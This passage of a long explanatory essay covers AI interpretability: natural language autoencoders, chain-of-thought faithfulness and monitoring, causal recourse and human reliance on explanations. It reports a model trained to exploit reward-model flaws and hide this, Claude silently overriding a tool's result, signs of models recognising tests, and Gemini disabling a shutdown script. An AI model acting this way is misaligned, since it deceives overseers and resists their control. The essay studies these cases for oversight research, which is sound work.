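A reconstructor that always produced the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The trained reconstructors score between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can score well without being true or even readable. To make the descriptions readable, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of texts. Another Claude model wrote the summaries after being told to imagine what a language model would be processing at that point. This stage alone gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. In the main training, they penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from this style. In early experiments without the first stage, some verbalisers produced garbled text even as their scores rose.

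Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited one of the descriptions to test whether they reflect something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". It normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that description. They then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to Claude's activation.

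When they made this addition strong enough, no lines ended in "rabbit", and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense.

The edit might also have made the word "mouse" more likely without changing any plan. Another experiment reduces this worry. The prompt asked for an odd number but included a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered the activation to match, Claude gave odd numbers much more often, even though the edit did not mention odd numbers. However, this behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

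The descriptions also contain invented details. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one description of the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims about a text's general theme were correct more often than specific claims, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the score improved.

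Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions help people investigate a model. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the program that scores its answers during training, and to hide this. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that the program rewarded chocolate. An AI agent had to discover the motive behind these habits without seeing the training data. Anthropic reports that the agent succeeded 12–15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

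This is a large improvement, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. The results also depended on the layer. Descriptions from a later layer often mentioned individual habits but not the motive behind them.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation. The description may still be wrong about what the activation does. Suppose someone describes A as "the applicant with 4 income points, whom the lender refused because of a bad reference", but has invented the reason for the refusal. Anyone with the table of applicants could still recover A's details perfectly from this description, because only A has 4 income points.

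Their example is a description with two claims, that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim might be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, removing the second wouldn't lower the score, so the score is no evidence that the model is deciding to soften bad news.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although the results were noisy. This might suggest that the score rewards truth. Šekrst and Geld reply that all the deleted claims were about the text the model was reading, not about what the model was doing with it. Deleting false claims related to the text also did more damage than deleting unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the score rewards closeness to the original activation,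 which true claims about the text usually provide.

As Šekrst and Geld acknowledge, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not treat the score as proof either. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes, using them to suggest hypotheses, and testing those hypotheses in other ways. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

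In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer in advance and ignored the tool, and a separate tracing method supported this explanation. The edited rhymes are also an independent check, because the researchers observed what Claude wrote rather than relying on the reconstruction score.

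Such checks are harder when the description concerns something nobody can observe, such as whether a model believes someone is testing it. Anthropic reports that the descriptions showed signs of this belief on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The signs became more common when researchers pushed Claude's activations towards those from a prompt that described a test. When the researchers made test prompts more realistic, the signs became less common or did not change in frequency.

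Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from ordinary use. But they argue that a state representing artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond to these changes just as a belief about being tested would. The experiments therefore support the existence of a state but don't establish that the verbaliser describes it correctly. Finding hidden beliefs and goals is among the main reasons to use the tool, but hypotheses about them are also the hardest to check independently, as users are advised to do.

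Šekrst and Geld propose listing claims that identify an activation separately from claims about what it does, and testing a sample of the second kind by intervention. A researcher could edit one claim and rebuild the activation. If the rebuilt activation does not change, the score is not evidence for the claim. If it does change, the researcher can make the same change in the model and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

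### When an incomplete chain of thought is useful

Some researchers think hint tests make chains of thought look less faithful than they are. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that a chain that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because a short text cannot include everything a network computes. Many chains that had failed a hint test passed on other measures of fidelity, and for some models more than half did. When models were allowed more computation to answer, the share of chains that mentioned the hint rose to as much as 90% in some settings.

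They also found that a hint can change the answer by changing the chain, even when the chain does not mention the hint. With D's application, the phone might lead the model to write that D seems financially secure, and the model might approve the loan because of that sentence. The chain would then be a cause of the approval, but an auditor still could not learn about the phone bonus from reading it.

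The dispute is partly about what "faithful" means. Barez and colleagues expect a faithful chain of thought to disclose every critical cause of the answer, though not every internal step. A hint that changed the answer seems to be such a cause. They still recommend that people keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring.

In monitoring, a person or another model reads the chain of thought for signs of mistakes or misconduct. A chain that leaves out a great deal can still reveal a problem. Young's results are somewhat encouraging, since the chains were most likely to acknowledge the hints that involved breaking rules.

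Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that whether a chain of thought is faithful and whether it helps a monitor are separate questions. In one study, they asked models to find security flaws in code. When they removed a component of DeepSeek-14B's activations associated with identifying a flaw, 15 of its 59 verdicts changed. Removing a random component changed between 5 and 11. This is modest evidence that the reasoning written in the chain contributes to the answer.

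Access to the chains still did not make the monitor reliable. Li and colleagues gave a panel of three language models the code, the chain, the model's answer and a reference answer, and asked it to grade each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The panel's grades matched a human reviewer's only 42% of the time. Grading every analysis as correct would have matched 53% of the time.

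Another study by Li and colleagues had nearly the opposite result. The prompts included an authority's suggested answer, and a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed because of it. But a rule that used only the final answers did equally well, so the chains of thought may have contributed nothing to the monitor's success. Seven analyses failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the changes, and the fidelity of the chains remained unknown.

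A developer who wants to rely on a monitor therefore has to test it on new cases and against a simple baseline. Gema and colleagues did this with two monitors that tried to detect when an answer followed the user's preference. Reading the chain of thought helped GPT-4o-mini both when the cue came from the user and when it came from a tool, but it detectably helped the newer GPT-5.6-Luna only when the cue came from the user.

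The argument for monitoring is stronger when a model cannot do a task without writing out its reasoning. A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before producing the next word. To carry out more, it has to write intermediate results in its chain of thought and use them as input. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without readable intermediate steps. They calculated upper bounds on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models and released a program that calculates them for other networks.

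*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves limits on what a trained model can do without the content of its chain of thought. If a chain raises accuracy above these limits, its steps must build on one another, and the number of steps must grow with the size of the problem. In an experiment with open-weight models, performance on one such problem fell to the baseline when the models had to answer without their chains.

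However, *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that even when a model needs its chain of thought, a monitor reading it may see the wrong derivation. The paper also cites evaluations by Guan and colleagues (2026), who found that most leading models are fairly easy, but not perfectly easy, to monitor.

The argument from necessity also does not apply to short tasks. Claude can add 36 and 59 without writing anything down, so its explanation could be wrong without affecting the answer. Applying the lender's formula takes only two additions, so a language model could reach its decision on A before writing any of its reasoning. A would have more reason to trust the written reasoning if the decision required a long calculation, such as reconciling several years of bank statements.

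## Does acting on an explanation require knowing the causes?

A lender can give a counterfactual explanation without knowing what causes anything outside its own model. "With three more income points, you would have got the loan" is true of the formula whatever else income affects in A's life, and Wachter and colleagues note that such statements therefore need no causal knowledge. But to follow the statement as advice, A has to raise their income, which may also change their savings. Critics conclude that people need to know about causes before they can rely on such advice. Researchers who edit and steer language models have a similar dispute.

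### When one change leads to another

In the loan example, each extra point of income raises savings by half a point. A has a score of 7 and could reach 10 in several ways.

| What A does | New score | Is A more likely to repay? |
|---|---|---|
| Gains 3 income points, assuming savings stay the same | 7 + 3 = 10 | Yes |
| Gains 2 income points, and savings rise by 1 as a result | 6 + 4 = 10 | Yes |
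| Applies from a borrowed recent phone | 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 | No |

The first row treats income and savings as independent, and so asks A for one more income point than necessary. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed causal recourse, which includes the side effects of an action in the calculation. For A, it works like this:

1. Work out what is particular to A. If savings equal half of income plus a personal amount, A's personal amount is 3 − 2 = 1.
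2. Set income to its new value, 6.
3. Recalculate whatever depends on income. Savings become 3 + 1 = 4, which gives a score of 10.

This calculation is counterfactual in the sense of Pearl's ladder because it concerns A rather than applicants in general. A computer then searches for the permitted action that leads to approval with the least effort, as in the ordinary recourse problem, but counts only the effort of what A does deliberately, so the extra savings point adds nothing to the total. Karimi and colleagues proved that, if the causal model is correct, this advice never requires more effort than advice taken directly from a counterfactual explanation.

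In their loan example, an applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, and the lender requires salary plus five times the bank balance to reach $225,000. The applicant would qualify if the salary alone rose by $25,000 or the balance alone rose by $5,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance, which is enough to qualify.

Ignoring side effects can also produce advice that fails. A model of crop yields might recommend moving a rice paddy to higher ground. But if the temperature drops by 1°C for every 100 metres of height, the move may not improve the predicted yield.

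Karimi and colleagues compared the two kinds of advice on German credit records. For a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months, the standard advice was to wait six years. The advice from causal recourse was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. By the researchers' measure, this required 42% less effort. For 50 people with unfavourable predictions, the standard advice required an average of 39% more effort than causal recourse when the model was a logistic regression and 65% more when it was a decision tree. Nobody followed the advice, so these figures depend on the causal equations being right, and those equations came from fitting straight lines to the data.

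If the equation is wrong, A could be denied the loan. For example, if A had to spend the extra income on rent, savings would stay at 3 and gaining two income points would raise the score only to 9. The cruder advice to gain three points would still work. Treating features as independent is therefore risky unless the side effects help the applicant, in which case it is safe but wasteful.

### Features and actions

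People can change a feature only by doing something that affects it, and *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) argues that explanations often ignore this. Suppose a lender considers income and length of employment, and tells an applicant to earn more. Moving to a better-paid job would raise income but reset length of employment to zero, so the lender might refuse again. Waiting for a pay rise would improve both features, and a smaller rise than the explanation specified might be enough.

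This is the first of four assumptions that Barocas and colleagues think people overlook:

- Each recommended change corresponds to a clear action in the real world.
- The spread of values in the training data is enough to put different features on a common scale. But the data cannot show whether one more savings point would be harder for A than one more income point.
- The advice has no consequences for other parts of the person's life.
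- The model stays the same over time, gives only yes-or-no decisions, and always responds to a feature in the same direction, so that more savings never count against anyone.

Time also affects which advice is useful. An applicant might be able to qualify for credit either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in the same job for another six months. If getting the pay rise would take six months of hard work, it would be easier to wait. Someone who needs credit at once and can move immediately to a better-paid job might prefer the advice about income.

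Barocas and colleagues treat gaming as another result of the gap between features and actions. A lender that recommends a change usually expects applicants to achieve it in a particular way, but they may find others. Barocas and colleagues conclude that a decision-maker could rule out gaming and account for side effects only by building its model from features that directly cause the outcome.

Even that would not tell the lender what suits A. To know this, the lender would have to learn about A's job prospects, family and rent, which A might not want to share. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox here, because explanations are supposed to increase people's autonomy, but tailoring them requires intruding on people's privacy. The lender could instead offer many explanations and let A choose, though enough of them would reveal the model.

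### Getting approved and becoming able to repay

Causal recourse does not prevent gaming. It accounts for how features affect one another but still aims only to change the decision, so it would recommend the borrowed phone if that were the easiest way to do so. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) distinguish *acceptance*, a favourable decision, from *improvement*, a favourable change in what the model is trying to predict. For example, a hospital might admit visitors if a model predicts that they do not have Covid. Cough drops could change the prediction by hiding a visitor's symptoms, but the visitor would be just as infectious, whereas vaccination would reduce the risk that the visitor has Covid.

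Their method looks for the action that takes the least effort while giving a person a high enough probability of improvement, so it recommends changing only causes of the outcome. They tested it on four simulated data sets, with 10 runs of 200 people each. In one, an employer predicts whether programmers have senior-level skill from their degree, their experience and their activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. In the simulation, skill causes GitHub activity and not the other way round. The table shows results for this data set and for one based on Covid screening. Both causal methods aimed for a 95% chance of success, and "retrained" refers to new models fitted to the original data.

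| Data set and advice | Achieved improvement | Accepted | Accepted by retrained models | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers: counterfactual explanation | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
| Programmers: causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.11 |
| Programmers: improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |
| Covid: counterfactual explanation | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Covid: causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0.54 |
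| Covid: improvement-focused | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1.97 |

The programmers who followed the first two kinds of advice looked busier on GitHub but remained unqualified. Those who followed the third got a degree or more experience, which took about a hundred times as much effort as causal recourse. König and colleagues argue that the extra effort protects applicants against changes in the model. Their argument held for the programmers but not in the Covid simulation, where retrained models accepted nearly everyone who had only treated their symptoms.

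Using only causal features does not guarantee improvement either. In a simulation where every feature was a cause, counterfactual explanations led to improvement in 41% of cases and causal recourse in 43–49%, depending on the settings. Both methods stop recommending changes once the model predicts about an even chance of a good outcome, so roughly half of the people who just reach that threshold will still have a bad one.

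Improvement-focused advice would tell A to increase income or savings and would not mention the phone. The lender would benefit, and so might A, who could otherwise get a loan that is hard to repay. But A would never learn about the phone bonus, so could not object to it. König and colleagues accept this limitation. They say that someone who wants to contest a decision needs an explanation that is true to the model, while someone who wants to improve needs one that is true to the world. If a Covid model penalised applicants for their country of origin, König and colleagues would also tell them so, although nobody can act on it. They also allow that gaming may be justified when the model is morally questionable.

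### Advice that stops working when people follow it

Lenders retrain their models, and people who follow advice change the data that the next model learns from. Suppose the German furniture shop told refused customers that it would have accepted them if they had used an iPhone. If enough of them then borrowed one, the phone would no longer indicate a high income, and a retrained model would give it no weight. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, studied when advice still works after such retraining. Their test is whether the best possible model trained on the new data still accepts people whom the original model would accept after they followed the advice.

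They proved that, if there are no hidden common causes, advice can invalidate itself in only two ways. The more obvious one is that the advice is to change an effect of the outcome, such as GitHub activity. The other is that the advice is to change a cause, but the original decision or the choice of advice relied on an effect of the outcome.

Their example of the second problem shows that advice to change a real cause can fail. An employer wants qualified programmers, and qualification depends on a degree and on an unmeasured trait, autonomy. A degree raises the share of people who are qualified from 45% to 55%. People without degrees are active on GitHub only if they are qualified, but everyone with a degree is active. The employer rejects everyone who is inactive and advises them to get a degree.

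The rejected people are the least autonomous 55% of those without degrees, and a degree makes only about 18% of them qualified. Suppose the employer retrains the model on 1,000 new applications, and 200 of them come from people who got degrees on the employer's advice. About 36 of those people are qualified. Another 400 applications come from ordinary applicants with degrees, of whom 220 are qualified. The model's inputs do not distinguish the two groups, and only 43% of the 600 are qualified. If the employer requires at least a 50% probability of being qualified, the retrained model rejects all of them, including those who already had degrees.

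König and colleagues identify conditions that prevent this. One is that the unmeasured influences change between applications, as the weather or a patient's mood might. They also ran simulations, including one that used real data to predict first-year college grades. They retrained each model on data, a third of which came from people who had followed the advice. In the college example, acceptance fell by nearly 80% for people who had followed counterfactual explanations or causal recourse. Acceptance did not fall in any simulation for people who had followed improvement-focused advice.

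The fall was this large partly because König and colleagues deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so the first two methods always recommended gaming. Their college simulation also assumed a causal graph (a diagram of what affects what) and simple linear effects. The results show what happens when gaming is easy and many people do it, but not how often this happens among real borrowers.

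### How much does anyone need to know?

The main objection to these methods is that they need causal equations or graphs, which König and colleagues said in 2022 are "rarely readily available in practice". The most precise version of improvement-focused recourse needs an equation for every variable, like the one that links A's savings to income. A weaker version needs only the causal graph, and estimates the average effect of an action on similar people. Both versions become unreliable if an unmeasured factor influences several variables, and it is difficult to test whether one does.

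Without full knowledge of the causes, guarantees that acting on an explanation will work are weaker. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, reports a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model, and a later method that offers a high probability of success given only the causal graph. The programmers who took the employer's advice had an 18% chance of becoming qualified, but someone who knew only the average effect of a degree would have estimated 55%.

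König and colleagues nevertheless argue that guiding action is impossible without causal knowledge. This is true if everyday knowledge of causes counts. A already knows that a pay rise is unlikely to reduce savings, and with the lender's formula this is enough to see that three more income points would do. Causal equations are needed when the lender wants to find the least demanding advice, or when an action has effects that counteract one another.

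A lender can also make its advice more reliable without learning about causes, by promising to use the current formula if A reapplies within a fixed period. That would protect A if the model were retrained, but not from unexpected side effects. König and colleagues object to such promises when following the advice does not make applicants more likely to repay, because the lender would be committing itself to wrong decisions. If it guaranteed approval to anyone who borrowed a phone, it would have to approve A for doing so, with no new reason to expect repayment.

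### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Developers are in a better position than lenders because they can run experiments on every part of a model. It seems natural to find the part responsible for a behaviour and then change that part. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this approach on facts stored in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters.

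They located each fact with a method called causal tracing. In one example, the prompt is "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the model has to supply "Seattle".

1. Run the prompt normally and save the activations. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%.
2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.1%.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activations in a few neighbouring layers.
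4. Measure how much of the lost probability returns. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry the fact.

They then used ROME, which edits the weights of a single layer, to replace the fact with a false one. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best in the layers where the recovery was largest.

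Across 652 facts, stronger tracing results did not go with more successful edits. The correlation between the two was −0.13 in layer 6, where this model is usually edited, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

This is partly because the edits nearly always worked. Average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and three other editing methods. In these comparisons the choice of layer explained less of the variation, 58.5% on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

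Hase and colleagues think tracing does show where the model carries a fact while processing a prompt, but not where a developer can best change that fact. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information in others, so many layers could store a fact even though only some do. Their evidence comes from short English prompts and two fairly small models, and larger models may behave differently.

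This result complicates a simple version of the causal view, because tracing is an intervention and the effects it measures are real. Developers who know what happens when they restore an activation still may not know what happens when they change a weight. They found where to edit by trying the edit in different layers. Finding the cause can still help in other tasks. Orgad and colleagues cite a robot-learning project that estimated which training examples were harming performance and achieved leading results with 33% of the original data.

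### Steering without looking inside

A developer may be able to change a model's behaviour without an explanation of its internals. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods that use a model's activations with two that developers already relied on, prompting and fine-tuning. The task was to make the model bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to unrelated instructions.

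They used two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and tested each at two layers with 500 concepts per layer. Another language model gave every answer a mark of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (*c*), for following the instruction (*i*) and for fluency (*f*). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 ÷ (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any mark is 0, the score is 0, so an answer that mentions the bridge in every sentence but ignores the user's question gets 0. An answer with marks of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5. This rule matters because pushing an activation too hard can easily ruin an answer. Wu and colleagues chose the strength of each intervention on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

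Prompting did best, followed by fine-tuning. A new method that learns one direction in the activations from labelled examples came close to both. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive, and did worse than simply using the difference between the average activations for texts with and without the concept. The activation methods did better at detecting whether a text contained a concept, and the difference between averages was among the best at this.

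The comparison was harder for sparse autoencoders in one respect, because the supervised methods learned each concept from 144 labelled examples, whereas an autoencoder learns without labels. If the automatic description of an item is wrong, steering with that item will produce the wrong concept. That would explain some of the low scores, but developers would have the same problem, since they have to choose an item by its description.

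*Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes Wu and colleagues' ranking, arguing that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. Its evidence comes from AxBench ratings for two layers of the larger Gemma model and material from several Stack Exchange forums. The ranking may therefore depend on how researchers choose and label the concepts. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench's original results but still expect knowledge of a model's internals to be useful where retraining would be expensive or might cause new problems.

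### Is it enough that a method works?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team defends the pragmatic view that developers who reliably get the right behaviour by rewriting a prompt or altering an activation don't first have to prove that they have found the model's real concepts.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a task supports a prediction about new conditions only if it rules out explanations that would not hold there. Suppose a developer adds a direction to a model's activations and the model starts refusing harmful requests. The direction might represent harm, or it might represent wording common in the test prompts. Either would explain the test results, but only the first gives a reason to expect success when someone disguises a harmful request in unfamiliar language. Joshi and colleagues call such a direction a "control handle" and think the test does not justify calling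 it the model's concept of harm. A's borrowed phone is a control handle on the lender's decision, and it works only until the lender removes the bonus.

They support this with cases in which methods stopped working. Edits failed when someone rephrased the question, probes became inaccurate on new kinds of text, and steering had the wrong strength outside the original conditions. They accept that a method may be good enough for exploration without a causal justification, but where safety is at stake, they want to know in advance when it will stop working.

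Joshi and colleagues propose *identification* as the remedy, which means showing that the evidence leaves only one answer, or only answers whose differences do not matter for the task. For example, if a text's sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of those data can establish which of the two a direction represents. The developer needs examples in which one changes without the other. Joshi and colleagues also think some tasks need less identification than others. Steering a model may only require finding a group of related concepts, while editing one piece of knowledge requires separating it from the rest.

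Their examples are good evidence that success in one setting may not carry over to another, but weaker evidence that identification would solve the problem, because its guarantees rest on assumptions about the data that may not hold for a large language model. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question whether stronger identification makes combining several interventions more reliable. A pragmatist could also test the method under more varied conditions, which requires no theory of the model's concepts. That works for conditions the developer can think of and reproduce, but an attacker will look for others.

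Binkyte and colleagues accept that statistical methods may be enough when a developer has a single goal and knows which limited changes to expect. In their view, a developer needs causal knowledge when a system has to meet several requirements at once, because they must know which correlations will persist. The rewritten prompt that stopped Gemini from disabling its shutdown script fits the simpler case, since the developers could rerun the same task and count how often the model complied. Those counts are much weaker evidence about an agent with different tools and conflicting instructions.

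## Do explanations improve people's decisions?

A loan officer who can read the lender's formula could notice that D's approval depends on a phone and overrule the decision. Advocates of readable models and clear explanations often expect people to catch mistakes this way, as the doctors did with the asthma rule. Researchers have tested this by giving people an AI system's advice, with or without an explanation, and comparing their decisions. Explanations have usually made little difference, and have sometimes made people worse at noticing the system's mistakes.

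### What counts as a better decision

The experiments mainly measure how well people predict the model's output, how often they follow its correct advice, how often they overrule its incorrect advice, and how accurate their final decisions are. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, defines *over-reliance* as accepting incorrect advice and *under-reliance* as rejecting correct advice. *Appropriate reliance* means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly.

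Suppose the lender's model only advises a loan officer, and applicants repay if their income and savings total at least 10 points. The model is then right about eight of the ten applicants, but it wrongly approves D and K because of their phones. The officer could use its advice in several ways.

| What the officer does | Correct advice followed | Mistakes overruled | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
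| Ignores the model and approves anyone with at least 9 points of income and savings | 6 of 8 | 1 of 2 | 7 of 10 |
| Follows all the advice | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 8 of 10 |
| Refuses everyone with a recent phone and otherwise follows the advice | 7 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 9 of 10 |
| Overrules only the approvals that depended on a phone | 8 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 10 of 10 |

An officer who follows all the advice does better than one who ignores it, but the lender would get the same decisions without an officer. Researchers call it *complementary performance* when a person and a model together are more accurate than either alone. Only the last two officers in the table achieve it.

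Whether explanations improve decisions is the strictest test, because people can do well on each of the other measures without deciding better. They can follow all the correct advice by accepting everything, or overrule every mistake by rejecting everything. They can also predict a model perfectly without knowing when it is wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that many earlier studies credited explanations with making people more accurate, although the AI alone would have been more accurate still. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

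Even over-reliance has competing definitions. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three signs of it:

- People accept advice more often than the system is right.
- They accept incorrect advice more often than correct advice.
- They accept incorrect advice that contradicts their own correct judgement more often than correct advice that contradicts their own mistake.

The officer who follows all the advice from a model that is right 80% of the time shows only the first sign, because they accept good and bad advice at the same rate.

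### A readable model of apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two or eight features, and participants either saw its formula or did not. All versions made the same predictions for the apartments used to compare the groups, so differences in people's decisions came from how the model was presented.

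The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group without a model. They practised on ten New York apartments and learned the actual prices. For each of twelve new apartments, those with a model then did the following:

1. They guessed what the model would predict.
2. They saw its prediction.
3. They gave their own estimate of the price.

The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high.

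People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output. On ordinary apartments, however, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model with its formula hidden. Following the model more closely would have helped them, because participants' estimates were on average less accurate than the model's. Seeing a formula also made people worse at correcting a serious mistake. On the three-bathroom apartment, where the model's prediction was too high, people who could see a formula stayed closer to that prediction than people who could not.

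The second experiment repeated this result with 750 people and prices typical of the whole United States. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. This experiment also measured how far the model changed people's minds:

weight of advice = size of the change in the person's estimate ÷ gap between the first estimate and the model's prediction

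Someone who raises an estimate from $1 million to $1.2 million after the model predicts $1.4 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the readable two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the details of the formula had distracted people from noticing that some apartments were unusual. In the fourth experiment, they showed some of the 800 participants a message pointing out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among participants who didn't get the message, those who saw the formula once again corrected the model less than those who didn't see it, but the difference was not significant among participants who got the message.

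These experiments used one kind of model, one task and participants who were not experts. Reading the model's formula did not help these participants estimate one price after another, but it did help the researchers, who were experts looking for a weakness. They saw that the formula overvalued bathrooms and chose the unusual apartments on that basis.

### Explanations that increase agreement

Bansal and colleagues designed their experiments to give people and the AI a good chance of correcting each other. The 1,626 participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

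On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. Together they reached 89% when the AI showed its confidence, and 88% when it also highlighted the words that supported its answer. On all three tasks, people and the AI together were more accurate than either alone, but no kind of explanation significantly improved on showing the AI's confidence.

On the beer reviews and logic questions, the averages hid two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, people given this explanation did about 5% better than the confidence-only group when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes there were obvious enough for participants to learn to rely on it less.

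They also tried giving an argument for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve.

More recent experiments also found that explanations can persuade people without helping them tell good advice from bad. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, once before and once after seeing the AI's suggestion. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, just short of the AI's 73%.

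When the AI disagreed with their first choice, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. The explanations listed the most influential facts about the student, using highlighting, a bar chart or text. Among people with no previous experience of AI, those who read the text switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so the text barely helped them tell the two cases apart. People with experience of AI switched 51.1% and 36.9% of the time. These subgroup comparisons are exploratory, so they are weaker evidence than the overall rates.

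Many participants did not read the explanations closely. In one explanation, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the people shown that explanation missed it. The AI had agreed with everyone's correct first choice in that case, so they had little reason to read on. Participants generally spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them. A loan officer who already wanted to approve D might likewise skip the line about the phone.

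The effect of an explanation can also depend on how much a person enjoys thinking hard, which psychologists call need for cognition. Cau and Spano (2025) found that explaining individual predictions improved accuracy when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, the explanations reduced over-reliance among people with a low need for cognition but increased it among people with a high need.

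### Experts using standard tools

Technical training does not remove these problems. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Six used a readable model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, and five used SHAP. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made the predicted chance of a high income jump at that age.

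Only four of the 11 identified this fault, even though the researchers asked them about the relationship between age and income. One noticed that the data listed the same kind of government job under three names. The group did better on a more general question, and ten recognised that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Few participants could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Participants also tended to favour deploying the model, even when they had noticed something suspicious or the researchers had replaced the explanations with nonsense. More experienced data scientists did this less. Everyone in the observed group had one of the tools, so the study does not show whether they would have found fewer faults without it. Still, a lender cannot assume its engineers will spot a questionable phone bonus just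 because they have a chart of the model.

### Results across many studies

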